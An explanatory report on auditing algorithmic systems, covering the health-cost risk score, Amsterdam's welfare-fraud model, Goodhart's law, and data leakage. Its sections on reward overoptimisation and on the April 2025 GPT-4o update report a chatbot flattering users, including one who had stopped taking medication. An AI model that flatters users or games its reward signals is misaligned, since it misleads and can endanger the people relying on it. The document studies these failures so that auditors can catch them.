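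These tests also apply to generative models. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses them to examine language models that grade other models' answers. Such a grader is unreliable if it gives the same answer different marks on different days, and invalid if it consistently rewards the wrong quality. Regrading the same answers will not reveal that a grader is invalid, because the marks will be the same each time, so an auditor has to compare them with other evidence of quality, such as experts' marks.

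### Health costs in place of health needs

Many US health systems run care management programmes for patients with complicated illnesses. The programmes provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments, which are expensive, so health systems use commercial scores to decide whom to enrol. By industry estimates, such scores cover about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used score at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The researchers had access to the score's inputs, outputs and target as well as the patients' later outcomes, a combination that outside researchers rarely get.

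The hospital automatically put forward any patient whose score was in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. The score predicted a patient's total medical costs over the coming year. Its developers had left race out of the inputs. According to Kroll and colleagues, the developers were worried about bias but did not see that predicting costs would introduce it.

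An auditor who checked the score only against that recorded target would have found that it treated Black and White patients alike, and would have passed it. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

The researchers then compared how ill the patients were. At the score that triggered automatic referral, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. This happened because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Every patient in the study had insurance, but the paper suggests other reasons for the cost gap, including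 transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. It does not establish how much each contributes.

To see how this affected places on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatic referrals from 17.7% to 46.5%. No developer could expect to match that, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which nobody knows when the score is calculated.

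A more realistic test was to train new models on different targets. The researchers built three, using the same method and the same inputs, and tested them on held-out data. These are the results for the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest:

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
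| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, but that group then accounted for less of the hospital's spending. The programme was partly meant to save money, so cost was a defensible target, and a hospital that cared only about savings might have kept it. The hospital has to decide how much it values savings relative to helping the sickest patients, because that can't be determined from the data.

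Doctors had the final say over enrolment but made little difference to the share of Black patients. Black patients were 19.2% of those enrolled, against 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. The paper credits doctors with correcting a small part of the bias, although by its own statistical test the difference could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have raised the share to 26.9%.

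The score's manufacturer repeated the single-hospital analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. In that data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### How to audit a target

Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, turned this study into a method that other organisations can use. Developers often call the recorded target a label, so the playbook calls the fault label-choice bias. Its authors say that in their work with health organisations this has been far more common than a model that aims at the right target and misses it for some groups. The core of the method has four steps:

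1. State the ideal target. Ask what decision the score informs and what the person making it most needs to know. For the care programme, that is which patients have health needs that extra help could ease.
2. State the actual target, as a particular variable in a particular dataset. Staff may not know it. In the playbook's example, the team using a tool can say only that it predicts "risk", and the auditor has to read the developer's promotional material to learn that it predicts costs.
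3. Compare groups at equal scores. Sort people into bands by score, then work out the average of the ideal target in each band, separately for each group.
4. Change the target or stop. Retrain the model on something closer to the ideal target and repeat the comparison. If the data don't exist, collect them. If nothing works, suspend the tool.

The tool passes the third step if, at every score,

average need in group A = average need in group B

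The comparison matters most at the score where the decision changes, such as the cutoff for the top 3% in the care programme. An organisation that does not record race can estimate it from surnames and addresses. These estimates work for comparing groups but are much less reliable for individuals.

The playbook gives other examples of mismatched targets. Clinics predict which patients will miss appointments. Ideally they would predict who will choose to miss one, but the recorded target also includes people who had no way of getting there. Models that predict the onset of a disease usually learn from billing codes, and whether a patient gets a code depends partly on the doctor, the hospital and the insurer.

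The right comparison also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Places in a care programme are scarce, so giving one to a healthy patient takes it from a sick one. In an emergency department, seeing somebody too soon takes only the time of a quick examination, while a delay could be fatal, so for the playbook, emergency doctors and nurses listed the conditions they would least want to miss. A common triage index was much better at catching these conditions in White patients than in Black patients.

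This audit needs a second measure of the ideal target, and that measure will have faults of its own. A chronic condition is recorded only if the patient sees a doctor, so the 4.8 conditions found among Black patients may be an undercount. The playbook recommends using several measures, preferably ones that don't share the same weakness. In the housing benefit example, the city could ask caseworkers to investigate a random sample of claims, whatever their scores. This would show how often claims from each group break the rules, without depending on whom caseworkers suspected in the past. An auditor also has to consider whether the tool has already changed the outcome. If a care programme works, its patients will be healthier a year later, and the score will seem to have overstated their needs.

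Comparing groups does not reveal a target that is equally wrong for everyone. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, points out that companies selling hiring software advertise their bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never let independent auditors test whether the software predicts job performance. One such tool gave the same video interview a much higher score after someone digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool that scored applicants at random would select every group at about the same rate and could pass a bias audit. The auditor should therefore also check that the ideal target rises with the score within each group.

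### Whether to predict at all

A better target is not always enough. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that some systems should not exist unless their developers can justify them. The paper defines predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. One of its seven objections is the mismatch between target and construct.

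Their most basic objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Two students may be equally likely to drop out, one because of failing grades and the other because of a planned move to another city, but tutoring would help only the first. As the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes the general problem, people making decisions usually want to know what would happen if they acted differently, whereas developers train models on what did happen. One hospital model learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of readmission, which was true because hospitals tended to put them in intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would take away the care that had lowered their risk. The care programme has a version of this problem even with the better target, because a count of chronic conditions does not show how much the programme would help.

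They also argue that many social outcomes are hard to predict by any method. COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, could use 137 facts about each person, yet a formula with two facts did nearly as well. Tools can also predict poorly when used in new places. In some areas that use one pre-trial score, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data used to build the score, so its thresholds lead courts to detain too many people.

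Another objection is mathematical. If two groups have different rates of the outcome, a tool whose scores mean the same thing in both will generally make unequal mistakes. Suppose a fraud tool catches 60% of the fraud in each of two groups of 1,000 people, and half of its flags are correct in each. If the first group contains 100 cases of fraud and the second 300, then:

- in the first group, it flags 60 guilty and 60 innocent people, or 6.7% of the 900 innocent
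- in the second group, it flags 180 guilty and 180 innocent people, or 26% of the 700 innocent

An innocent person in the second group is about four times as likely to face an investigation. Adjusting the tool to equalise that risk would make something else unequal, such as the share of flags that are correct.

The last two objections concern what happens after launch. People need a real chance to contest decisions, but providing explanations and staff to hear appeals uses up much of the money that automation was meant to save. People also change their behaviour to improve their scores, which is an example of the larger problem of optimising a metric.

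Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show that such a system is justified, rather than critics having to show that it is harmful. They would demand the most justification for systems that impose burdens, such as detention, on people who cannot go elsewhere, and little from a travel agency choosing whom to send advertisements. They started from 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight high-stakes systems and looked for evidence of all seven faults in each. They found some in every case, but more than half of the 56 entries in their table rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, which they attribute largely to companies' secrecy and a lack of research. Secrecy is a good reason to demand proof from a developer, but it is not evidence of any particular fault.

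The main reply is that human decision-making may be worse. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is costly, biased and inconsistent, and that officials rarely test the rules they write. Narayanan cites a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues that simulated using predictions in place of judges' decisions about whom to jail before trial. In the simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or the jailing rate fell by up to 41.9% with no more crime. Racial disparities also shrank.

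Narayanan responds that this leaves open how dangerous somebody must be before a court should jail them. Stevenson and Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. They concluded from the answers that no existing tool could identify people risky enough to justify detention. So a tool can outperform judges without justifying the decisions it is used for.

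The reply is strongest when the organisation must choose somebody anyway. The care programme had a limited number of places, and changing the prediction target would have done more for Black patients than the doctors did. Even then, there are alternatives to prediction. Wang and colleagues suggest simple published rules, or a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Narayanan adds that an agency could spend less on the model and use the money to help more people. Some theoretical work finds that this does more good under certain conditions. An auditor should ask whether the organisation has compared its tool with these options and with its own staff on the same cases. This is fair to both sides, because a developer whose tool is better can use the comparison to meet the burden of proof.

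### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to meet that burden with Smart Check, a system meant to detect welfare fraud ethically and effectively, which the city began work on in 2021, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Smart Check used 15 pieces of information to pick out applications for social assistance that might need investigating, which an employee then checked, according to the Dutch government's algorithm register. The city followed the recommended practices for responsible AI and spent heavily on the project. It later released several versions of the model and data on real applicants to Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, which had made a public records request.

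In the first bias tests, before the pilot, the model wrongly singled out migrants and men, according to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*. The city reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence than others, and listed its bias analysis in the register as one of the new approach's advantages. In the pilot, it ran the revised model on live applications. Some biases remained, and the model was now biased against women instead of men. The pilot showed that the system was still neither fair nor effective, the Pulitzer Center reports, and the city abandoned it.

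The target is one possible cause. The city wanted to find applications that broke the rules, but the register describes a model that flagged applications resembling those that had needed further investigation in the past. Which applications those were depends partly on whom staff chose to investigate. Reweighting changes how much each past case counts, but not the target. It is also possible that the people who applied during the pilot differed from earlier applicants, or that 15 facts are too few to predict who will break the rules. Investigating a random sample of applications, whatever their scores, would help to separate these explanations.

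Critics of prediction can fairly say that Amsterdam failed even though it was careful and had plenty of time and money. But the pilot served its purpose, because the city stopped when the live results were poor. Legara and colleagues recommend that institutions make this choice between stopping, running a limited pilot and deploying more widely. It is harder to say whether applicants are better off without Smart Check. Caseworkers also investigate people who have done nothing wrong, and to find out, the city would need to measure caseworkers' mistakes for each group, as it did the model's.

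## Checking what happens when a metric is optimised

A proxy can pass every validity test and still fail once software or people start working to raise it. This is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone tries to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The failure is hard to foresee because the data an auditor would normally check were collected before the pressure began.

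### Why a good proxy fails under pressure

In the mildest case, the proxy is the true value plus noise. Suppose a company scores its chatbot's answers, and the true value and the noise are independent, each with a normal distribution (the bell curve) and a mean of zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the average true value of an answer whose proxy score is p:

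expected true value = p × var(value) ÷ (var(value) + var(noise))

Here var stands for variance, a measure of spread. If the value has a variance of 4 and the noise a variance of 1, the fraction is 0.8, so answers that score 5 are worth 4 on average and answers that score 10 are worth 8. If the noise also has a variance of 4, answers that score 10 are worth only 5. The top-scoring answers tend to be worth less than their scores because the company chose them partly for lucky noise. But a higher score still means a better answer on average, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this to noise that depends on the value. If both are normally distributed and the value varies more than the noise, raising the proxy still raises the value.

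Real errors are often less well behaved. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 answers get a score equal to their true quality, which ranges evenly from 0 to 10. The other ten flatter the user and score 12, although their quality is only 2. Across all 1,000 answers the correlation between score and quality is 0.94, and a random sample of 50 would miss every flattering answer about 60% of the time. The result then depends on how selective the company is:

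| Answers the company keeps | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Top 100 | 9.8 | 8.8 |
| Top 10 | 12.0 | 2.0 |

An auditor can't judge a proxy by its correlation with the goal alone. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the result of optimising a proxy also depends on how common extreme errors are. If errors are normally distributed, their approximation implies that a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 keeps tracking the goal even when somebody picks the highest-scoring of about 50 billion options. If extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, they warn against keeping less than the top 14% of options at that correlation, or less than roughly the top half at a correlation of 0.9.

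Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in language models. Human judgements cost too much to collect in the numbers they needed, so a large reward model, which they called the gold model, stood in for people. They used its verdicts on pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, then optimised a language model against those. One of their methods was best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As they optimised harder, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n it followed this curve:

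gold score = d × (α − β × d)

The quantity d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model originally wrote, while α and β depend on things like the size of the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α ÷ 2β, and at twice that distance the gain is gone. The team fitted the curve to values of n up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to 60,000. The gold model is not a person, so the same peak shouldn't be expected with human judges. But an auditor can copy the design by keeping one judge out of training and watching for the point where its scores start to fall.

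A proxy can also fail because it is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. People often return to a chatbot that helps them, but daily reminders would bring them back without making it more helpful. People who gain from a high score can also game the proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019), following Manheim and Garrabrant, lists these two mechanisms, along with noise and extreme cases, as the four behind Goodhart's law.

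### How a ChatGPT update came to flatter its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) recounts that the model praised a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. A week after the release, OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of its mistakes, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

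OpenAI tests many small changes to ChatGPT separately and then combines them into an update. In training, the model first learns from example answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and several reward signals score them. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

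OpenAI has not published the weights, but invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer gets 0.8 from the main reward and 0.5 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback has a share w of the total weight, then:

candid = 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering = 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The two scores are equal when w is one third, and the flattering answer wins when w is higher. Suppose two teams each propose a feedback signal with a fifth of the total weight. If OpenAI tested either signal alone, the candid answer would win by 0.74 to 0.66. With both signals in place, feedback would have two fifths of the weight and the flattering answer would win by 0.72 to 0.68. Each team could truthfully report that its signal, tested alone, did not make the model prefer flattery.

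Before the launch, OpenAI ran four kinds of check. Its evaluations of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. In the fourth check, experts talked to the model, and some said it felt slightly off.

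OpenAI then launched the update, giving more weight to the positive signals from users than to the testers' judgement. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that, according to four employees, users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people and, according to three employees, set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. According to OpenAI's account, the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but an auditor would want to read the messages. Investigators may be able to read them, since 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed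 OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

Complaints began at once. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided that the update was a failure, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the restored version. The company kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

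OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to improve its A/B tests and announce even small updates, along with their known limitations. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them independently.

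Some observers suspected that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, thinks it was an honest error by people who had perhaps hundreds of measurements in the model's favour and only a feeling against it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rate at which users returned had become an important measure at OpenAI by then. This is compatible with Lambert's view, because a team can want to help people and still choose the version that brings them back most often.

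### How much to blame user feedback

Recent evidence suggests that removing human feedback from training would not stop chatbots being sycophantic, because most of the sycophancy is there before the feedback is used. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After learning from example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after learning from preferences between pairs of answers. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One model echoed users' opinions nearly 12 points more often after a later stage that rewarded checkable correct answers.

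That does not rule out the thumbs-up signal as a cause, because the signal came from live users of a product and these models were trained without it. Earlier findings on when in training sycophancy begins are also mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one team found it in models not yet trained on feedback, but a later check of OpenAI's base models did not find it.

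Whose feedback developers use seems to matter a good deal. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human preferences and measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which researchers built from the views of people in five countries. Much of this was harmless, because the users being agreed with were right. But when users made an invalid moral claim, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while the people in Community Alignment slightly favoured disagreement.

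They also found sources of pressure that an auditor would miss by looking only at the thumbs-up button. A model trained by an automated judge whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than one whose judge was told to play them down. Putting a profile of the user before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 points, averaged over 14 models, which fits OpenAI's remark that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports a related effect of training for warmth, which raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 points on ordinary questions and by 11 when users included their own beliefs.

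### Feeds that rank posts by engagement

Social media companies faced this problem earlier. A company may want to keep its users entertained, but *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that this goal is too vague to determine which post to show next. So platforms predict engagement (clicks, likes, replies and time spent) and rank posts by the total.

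In late 2017, engagement on Facebook was falling. The company responded with a metric called "meaningful social interactions", which gave different numbers of points to likes, comments and other responses and accounted for how close the people involved were. It launched in early 2018, according to the CNN report *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. Facebook checked that the metric measured something people valued by surveying more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, according to the version of the report carried by KEYT.

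Interactions on Facebook rose, but publishers and political parties noticed what the new formula rewarded. Company researchers found that both groups were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Memos show how Facebook rewarded outrage and toxicity* (2021). Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'* reports that Facebook's data scientists wrote of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. Facebook defended the change and attributed partisan divisions to history, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. The leaked memos are good evidence that staff saw publishers adapt, but they can't show how much the metric increased anger on the platform.

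That would also have been hard to measure with an ordinary A/B test. If publishers write angrier posts, users in both the old-formula and new-formula groups see them, so the comparison misses some of the harm.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on what engagement ranking selects. The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, before seeing the feed itself. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

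The table gives the differences between the algorithm's choices and the newest tweets, in standard deviations (SD). One SD is how far a rating of the newest tweets typically was from the average of those ratings.

| What participants rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger that the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger that the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
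| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| How the reader felt about the other political side | −0.17 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. It was therefore doing well on the metric, even though it chose political tweets that people wanted less than the newest ones.

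Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's 20 or so tweets by what the person wanted to see. The feed became less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it showed fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Survey answers are therefore also a proxy, and optimising for them has side effects. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study measured single moments, so it can't show whether the feed changes people's politics over time. The paper cites an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that lasted up to three months and found no significant effect on polarisation.

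A newer audit suggests that predicted replies may be the signal at fault. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) professed with the values in their feeds. Posts from accounts they followed tended to match their values (a correlation of 0.30), while posts that the algorithm promoted tended not to (−0.15), although a repeat of the study found a slight match for Republicans. People liked and reposted posts that agreed with their values, but the posts they replied to matched their values much less, and those that Democrats replied to conflicted slightly with theirs. Replies made up only 6.8% of reactions, yet X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to argue and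 the algorithm then shows them more to argue about, though they have not tested this cause directly.

### How to audit the rewards

The audit begins with an inventory of every signal that the system or its managers try to raise. It should cover rewards in training, the instructions given to automated judges, the measures that decide A/B tests, and staff targets. For each signal, the auditor records its weight, what it stands for, and how somebody could raise it without serving the goal. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* lists some of Facebook's past weights, and Merril and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report the weight of emoji reactions such as "love" and "angry". An inventory based on them might look like this:

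| Signal | Points | What it stands for | How to raise it without serving the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | Interest | Post things that everybody already agrees with |
| Emoji reaction | 5 from 2017; 0 to 2 by September 2020 | Emotional impact | Make people angry |
| Reshare | 5 in January 2018 | Worth passing on | Make a shocking claim |
| Comment | 15 to 30 in January 2018 | Conversation | Start a quarrel |

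The stated weights can mislead, because a signal that barely varies between outputs has little influence on which one wins. Suppose the main reward has 80% of the weight but differs between two outputs by only 0.05, while user feedback has 20% and differs by 0.3. The main reward then changes the total by 0.04 and feedback by 0.06, so feedback decides the outcome whenever they disagree. To compare the signals' influence, the auditor should multiply each weight by how much its signal typically varies between outputs.

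The auditor then asks the developers to remove one signal at a time from the finished system, retrain it, and compare the results. They start from the finished system because some faults appear only when signals are combined. In the invented example with two feedback signals, adding either one to the old model looked safe, but removing either one from the new model would make the candid answer score higher again, which would expose the problem. This test can miss a fault that either signal would cause alone, so the auditor should also have related signals removed together. Retraining a large model is expensive, but developers can run the comparison on a smaller one first, or re-score stored answers with different weights. For a feed, they only need to change the formula for some users. According to *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, Facebook eventually cut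 the value of the angry reaction to zero, with no effect on engagement. It could therefore have dropped the signal years earlier with little loss.

To learn anything from removing a signal, the auditor needs an independent measure that nobody optimises, like the gold score. For a chatbot, this could be a set of questions in which users state false beliefs, mixed with others in which they are right, so that a model can't pass by contradicting everyone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a set of 3,298 messages whose claims are false, disputed or impossible to verify, and their automated grader matched human judgements on about 92% of examples. An auditor who used it would need to add true claims and count separately how often the model wrongly contradicts them. For a feed, the measure could be a survey like the one on Twitter. Developers should run the test after every stage of training and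 plot the results beside the reward. If the reward keeps rising while the independent measure falls, they have optimised the reward too far.

The measure has to stay independent of the optimisation. If a team tries 50 versions and releases the one with the best sycophancy score, it has optimised that score, even though training never used it. A separate group should hold the test questions, replace some regularly, and reserve a final set for the release decision. The auditor can check who had access to the questions and how often the team ran the test.

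Some harms take longer to appear than an A/B test lasts. A flattering answer may earn a thumbs-up today and lead to a bad decision next month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use ChatGPT more, but the finding is reason enough not to treat daily use as proof of benefit. A company can keep a small, randomly chosen group on the old version for several months, then ask users of both versions whether the advice they received turned out well. Publishers adapt to a feed's formula, so for a feed it would be better to introduce the change in some regions before others and compare whole regions.

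Finally, the organisation needs a rule for what happens when its numbers and its experts disagree, and it should write the rule before anyone sees the results. OpenAI's new rule is that it will block a launch over qualitative signals even when the A/B tests look good. That is an improvement, but it leaves open how strong the signal must be and who decides. A fuller rule might have four parts:

1. Any expert tester can pause a launch by describing the concern and supplying example conversations.
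2. Other staff compare answers from the old and new versions without knowing which is which, using prompts chosen to bring out the problem.
3. If the comparison confirms the concern, the launch waits for a fix.
4. If the comparison is unclear, a named person decides and records the reasons.

An auditor should ask for past cases, since a rule that has never delayed a launch may not survive commercial pressure.

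### Whether this leaves only opinion

Developers may object that they use metrics to avoid relying on opinion. Experts disagree with one another, have favourites and can't talk to a model for long enough to notice rare faults. Lambert points out that models often feel odd and that it is often hard to say what is wrong with them. If any vague unease could stop a release, useful improvements would be delayed while staff argued about taste.

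The audit adds to metrics, so it avoids an objection that would be strong against abandoning them. Removing a signal, testing false beliefs and asking people months later all produce numbers. The proposed rule also turns a tester's feeling into something others can measure. For example, OpenAI could have turned "it feels off" into a count of how often each version praised a bad business plan.

Platforms can also use better measures without harming their business. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that using surveys in ranking can help platforms keep users. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment that compared an engagement-based feed, a newest-first feed and one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. The third feed showed people less toxic content, and they enjoyed the platform just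 as much.

Somebody still has to decide what the independent measure should reward, and that decision is partly a matter of opinion. Chatbot Arena's voters and Community Alignment's participants would give different answers about when a chatbot should disagree with its user. The organisation should therefore record whom it asked and why, so that people who would have chosen differently can challenge the decision.

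## Auditing the data and the training pipeline

A team can choose a good target and a sensible reward and still train a bad model, because the records the model learns from may be wrong. Auditors check for this by tracing some records from where they were first recorded to the table used to train the model. In the housing benefit example, each row of that table describes a past claim and contains the income the claimant declared, the pay employers reported, and a label, which here is the caseworker's decision on whether the claim broke the rules.

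### What can happen to one row

Suppose small employers report pay only every three months, and nobody wrote this down. An engineer who finds two of every three months blank may fill them with zeros, so the claimant seems to have earned nothing for most of the year.

The label can be wrong too. If one office uses the code for "rules broken" to close the claims of people who have moved away, the model learns that moving house is a sign of fraud.

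The pipeline then joins the claim to the pay records. A claimant with two jobs has two pay records for the same month, so a careless join produces two copies of the claim, each with only one of the wages. If one copy goes into the training data and the other into the test data, the model is tested on a claim whose answer it was trained on.

Units can change without notice. If the pay-data company switches some employers from monthly to weekly totals, a monthly wage of £1,600 appears as £369, and the income a claimant correctly declared no longer matches the pay data.

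Finally, there may be leakage, which in its simplest form means the model trains on information it will not have in use. The city sends a repayment letter only after it finds a breach, so a column with the date of that letter shows which past claims were found in breach. The column is always empty for a new claim, so the model would do very well in tests but badly on live claims.

None of these faults would make the software stop or report an error.

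### Data cascades

Faults like these can spread far before anyone notices. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, gave the name "data cascade" to a series of events in which an early data problem causes growing trouble later. In mid-2020 the team, at Google, interviewed 53 people who built AI for high-stakes uses such as cancer detection, lending and road safety. Of these, 23 worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. About 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project.

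The researchers traced the cascades to four causes:

| Cause | Share of interviewees | Example or result |
|---|---|---|
| The physical world was messier than the training data, or changed | 54.7% | Weather shifted traffic cameras slightly, and a model failed to detect violations |
| Developers made decisions about data that needed expertise they lacked | 43.4% | A model of likely poaching sites learned from data that left out most of the attacks |
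| The people supplying the data had different incentives or little training | 32.1% | Teams repeated expensive work, changed their data source or gave up |
| Organisations did not document data for one another | 20.8% | Teams threw away part or all of a dataset |

Cascades that began in the physical world took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always appeared after launch. In one example, models trained on clean images to detect eye disease failed on images with specks of dust.

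The interviewees knew that data mattered, but they had little reason to work on it. Publications about models brought them jobs and prestige, while improvements to data were hard to track and earned no reward. Clients expected "magic" and would rarely pay for careful collection. University courses used small, clean datasets, yet 74% of the interviewees had to collect data from scratch.

The 92% is a share of people, not projects, so it includes someone who had one bad project out of ten. The team also recruited some participants through personal contacts and relied on self-reports. The study is good evidence of how data faults develop and why they last, but it can't show how many systems have them.

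### Leakage in research

Scientists have found leakage in one field after another. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews from 17 fields, which together had found errors in 294 papers. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. They describe eight types of leakage, which fall into three groups:

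- Researchers fail to keep the training and test data apart. They have no test set, prepare the data or choose the inputs using both sets together, or leave copies of the same record in both.
- The model uses an input it should not have. One study predicted high blood pressure using data on whether patients took drugs for it.
- The test data do not represent the cases that the researchers make claims about. They come from an earlier period than the training data, from the same patients, or from an unusually easy sample.

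Leakage can invalidate a whole line of research. Several papers had claimed that complex models predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in all of them, and after they corrected it, the complex models had no real advantage.

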